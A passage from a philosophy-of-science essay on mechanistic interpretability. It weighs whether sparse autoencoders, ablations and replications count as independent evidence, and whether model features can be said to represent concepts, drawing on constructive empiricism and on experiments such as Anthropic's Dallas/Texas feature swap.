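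Schuster and Boge discuss tools older than sparse autoencoders, but they intend their criteria to apply generally. All tools for studying a model's internals read the same activations. Recording an activation doesn't change it, so this is less of a problem than it was for Skaer's two microscopes, which shared specimens that slicing might have damaged. The tools are more likely to share faults in how they analyze the activations. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are built on the assumption that a few directions are enough to describe each activation. If a model represents the months as points on a circle, two sparse autoencoders might both divide the circle into separate features, and their agreement wouldn't show that the model divides it that way.

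Adding more autoencoders that share the assumption wouldn't help. Replication by other groups has the same limit. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, reports that researchers from five organisations replicated and extended the work on graphs. Their work makes it less likely that a programming error at Anthropic explains the results, but it doesn't test assumptions that the groups share.

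A sparse autoencoder and an ablation are more independent of each other than two autoencoders are. The autoencoder is trained only to rebuild activations and gets no information about how they affect the answer, so its training doesn't guarantee that ablating one of its features will change the answer as expected. The two methods can also give different results. In earlier work at Anthropic that Ronge and colleagues discuss, a feature's activation was a poor guide to how much ablating it would change the output.

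The search method that Tanyel and Ayvaz criticise, by contrast, is trained to change the model's answer. If the direction it finds does change the answer, that doesn't independently confirm that the direction means anything. To count two results as separate evidence, a researcher therefore needs to know what each tool was trained to do, but doesn't need a theory of how language models work.

### Believing the numbers but not the features

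A constructive empiricist can accept almost all of these results. He can read the model's answers on a screen with the naked eye, and he can believe the recorded activations because they come from arithmetic that people could do on paper. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications for each token. If 500 people shared the work and each did one operation per second, they would finish in about a year.

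Computing a feature's value takes only a little more arithmetic, so he needn't doubt the value either. He can agree that the coffee feature had a certain value and that increasing it changed "margarita" to "coffee", and still leave open whether the model represents coffee at all.

Ronge and colleagues recommend something similar for practical reasons. They think people concerned with safety should worry less about what a feature represents and more about whether the effects of manipulating it are predictable. They compare this to approving a drug based on trials, without understanding everything it does in the body. Schuster and Boge quote a stronger view from Boge's earlier work, that weights and activations are "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content". An agnostic wouldn't say that, because he doesn't claim to know that the content is missing.

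The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) take the opposite side in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, arguing that language models really represent grammatical structure. They rely partly on interventions inside models. They call such structures "Real Patterns", which have helped people understand both brains and models. But an agnostic could use the same grammar to predict what a model will write without deciding whether the structure is in the model.

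It is hard to say what the agnostic would be leaving open. Ronge and colleagues adopt the philosopher Timo Freiesleben's definition, on which part of a model represents a concept if the part becomes active when the concept appears in the input, and if manipulating the part changes the role the concept plays in the output. If that is all "represents" means, anyone who accepts that both conditions are met already believes that the model represents the concept, as with van Fraassen's mouse. A realist who thinks the word means more than that should say what else it means.

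The agnostic has an argument here that van Fraassen lacked in the platelet case. He never described a rival arrangement that would produce the same pictures, but people can write down rival explanations of a network and test them. Suppose someone reads any output of the switch network above 0.5 as "yes". One explanation is that A counts the switches that are on. Another is that A registers only whether at least one is on. With B set to 0, both explanations correctly predict "no" when both switches are off and "yes" otherwise. Only the exact output, which is 2 when both switches are on, shows that A is counting.

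More careful measurement doesn't always settle which explanation is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical tasks and listed every candidate explanation. They found that different sets of components could reproduce the same behaviour, that one set could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the same intervention tests.

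A person can therefore believe in platelets and still have good reason to be cautious about a feature. In the Dallas experiment, swapping the Texas features for California ones made it unlikely that Haiku was relying only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. But the Texas features might stand for something narrower, such as having Austin as a capital. A researcher could test this by asking Haiku for the largest city in the state containing Dallas and making the same swap. If the answer changed from Houston to Los Angeles, that would be evidence against the narrower explanation.
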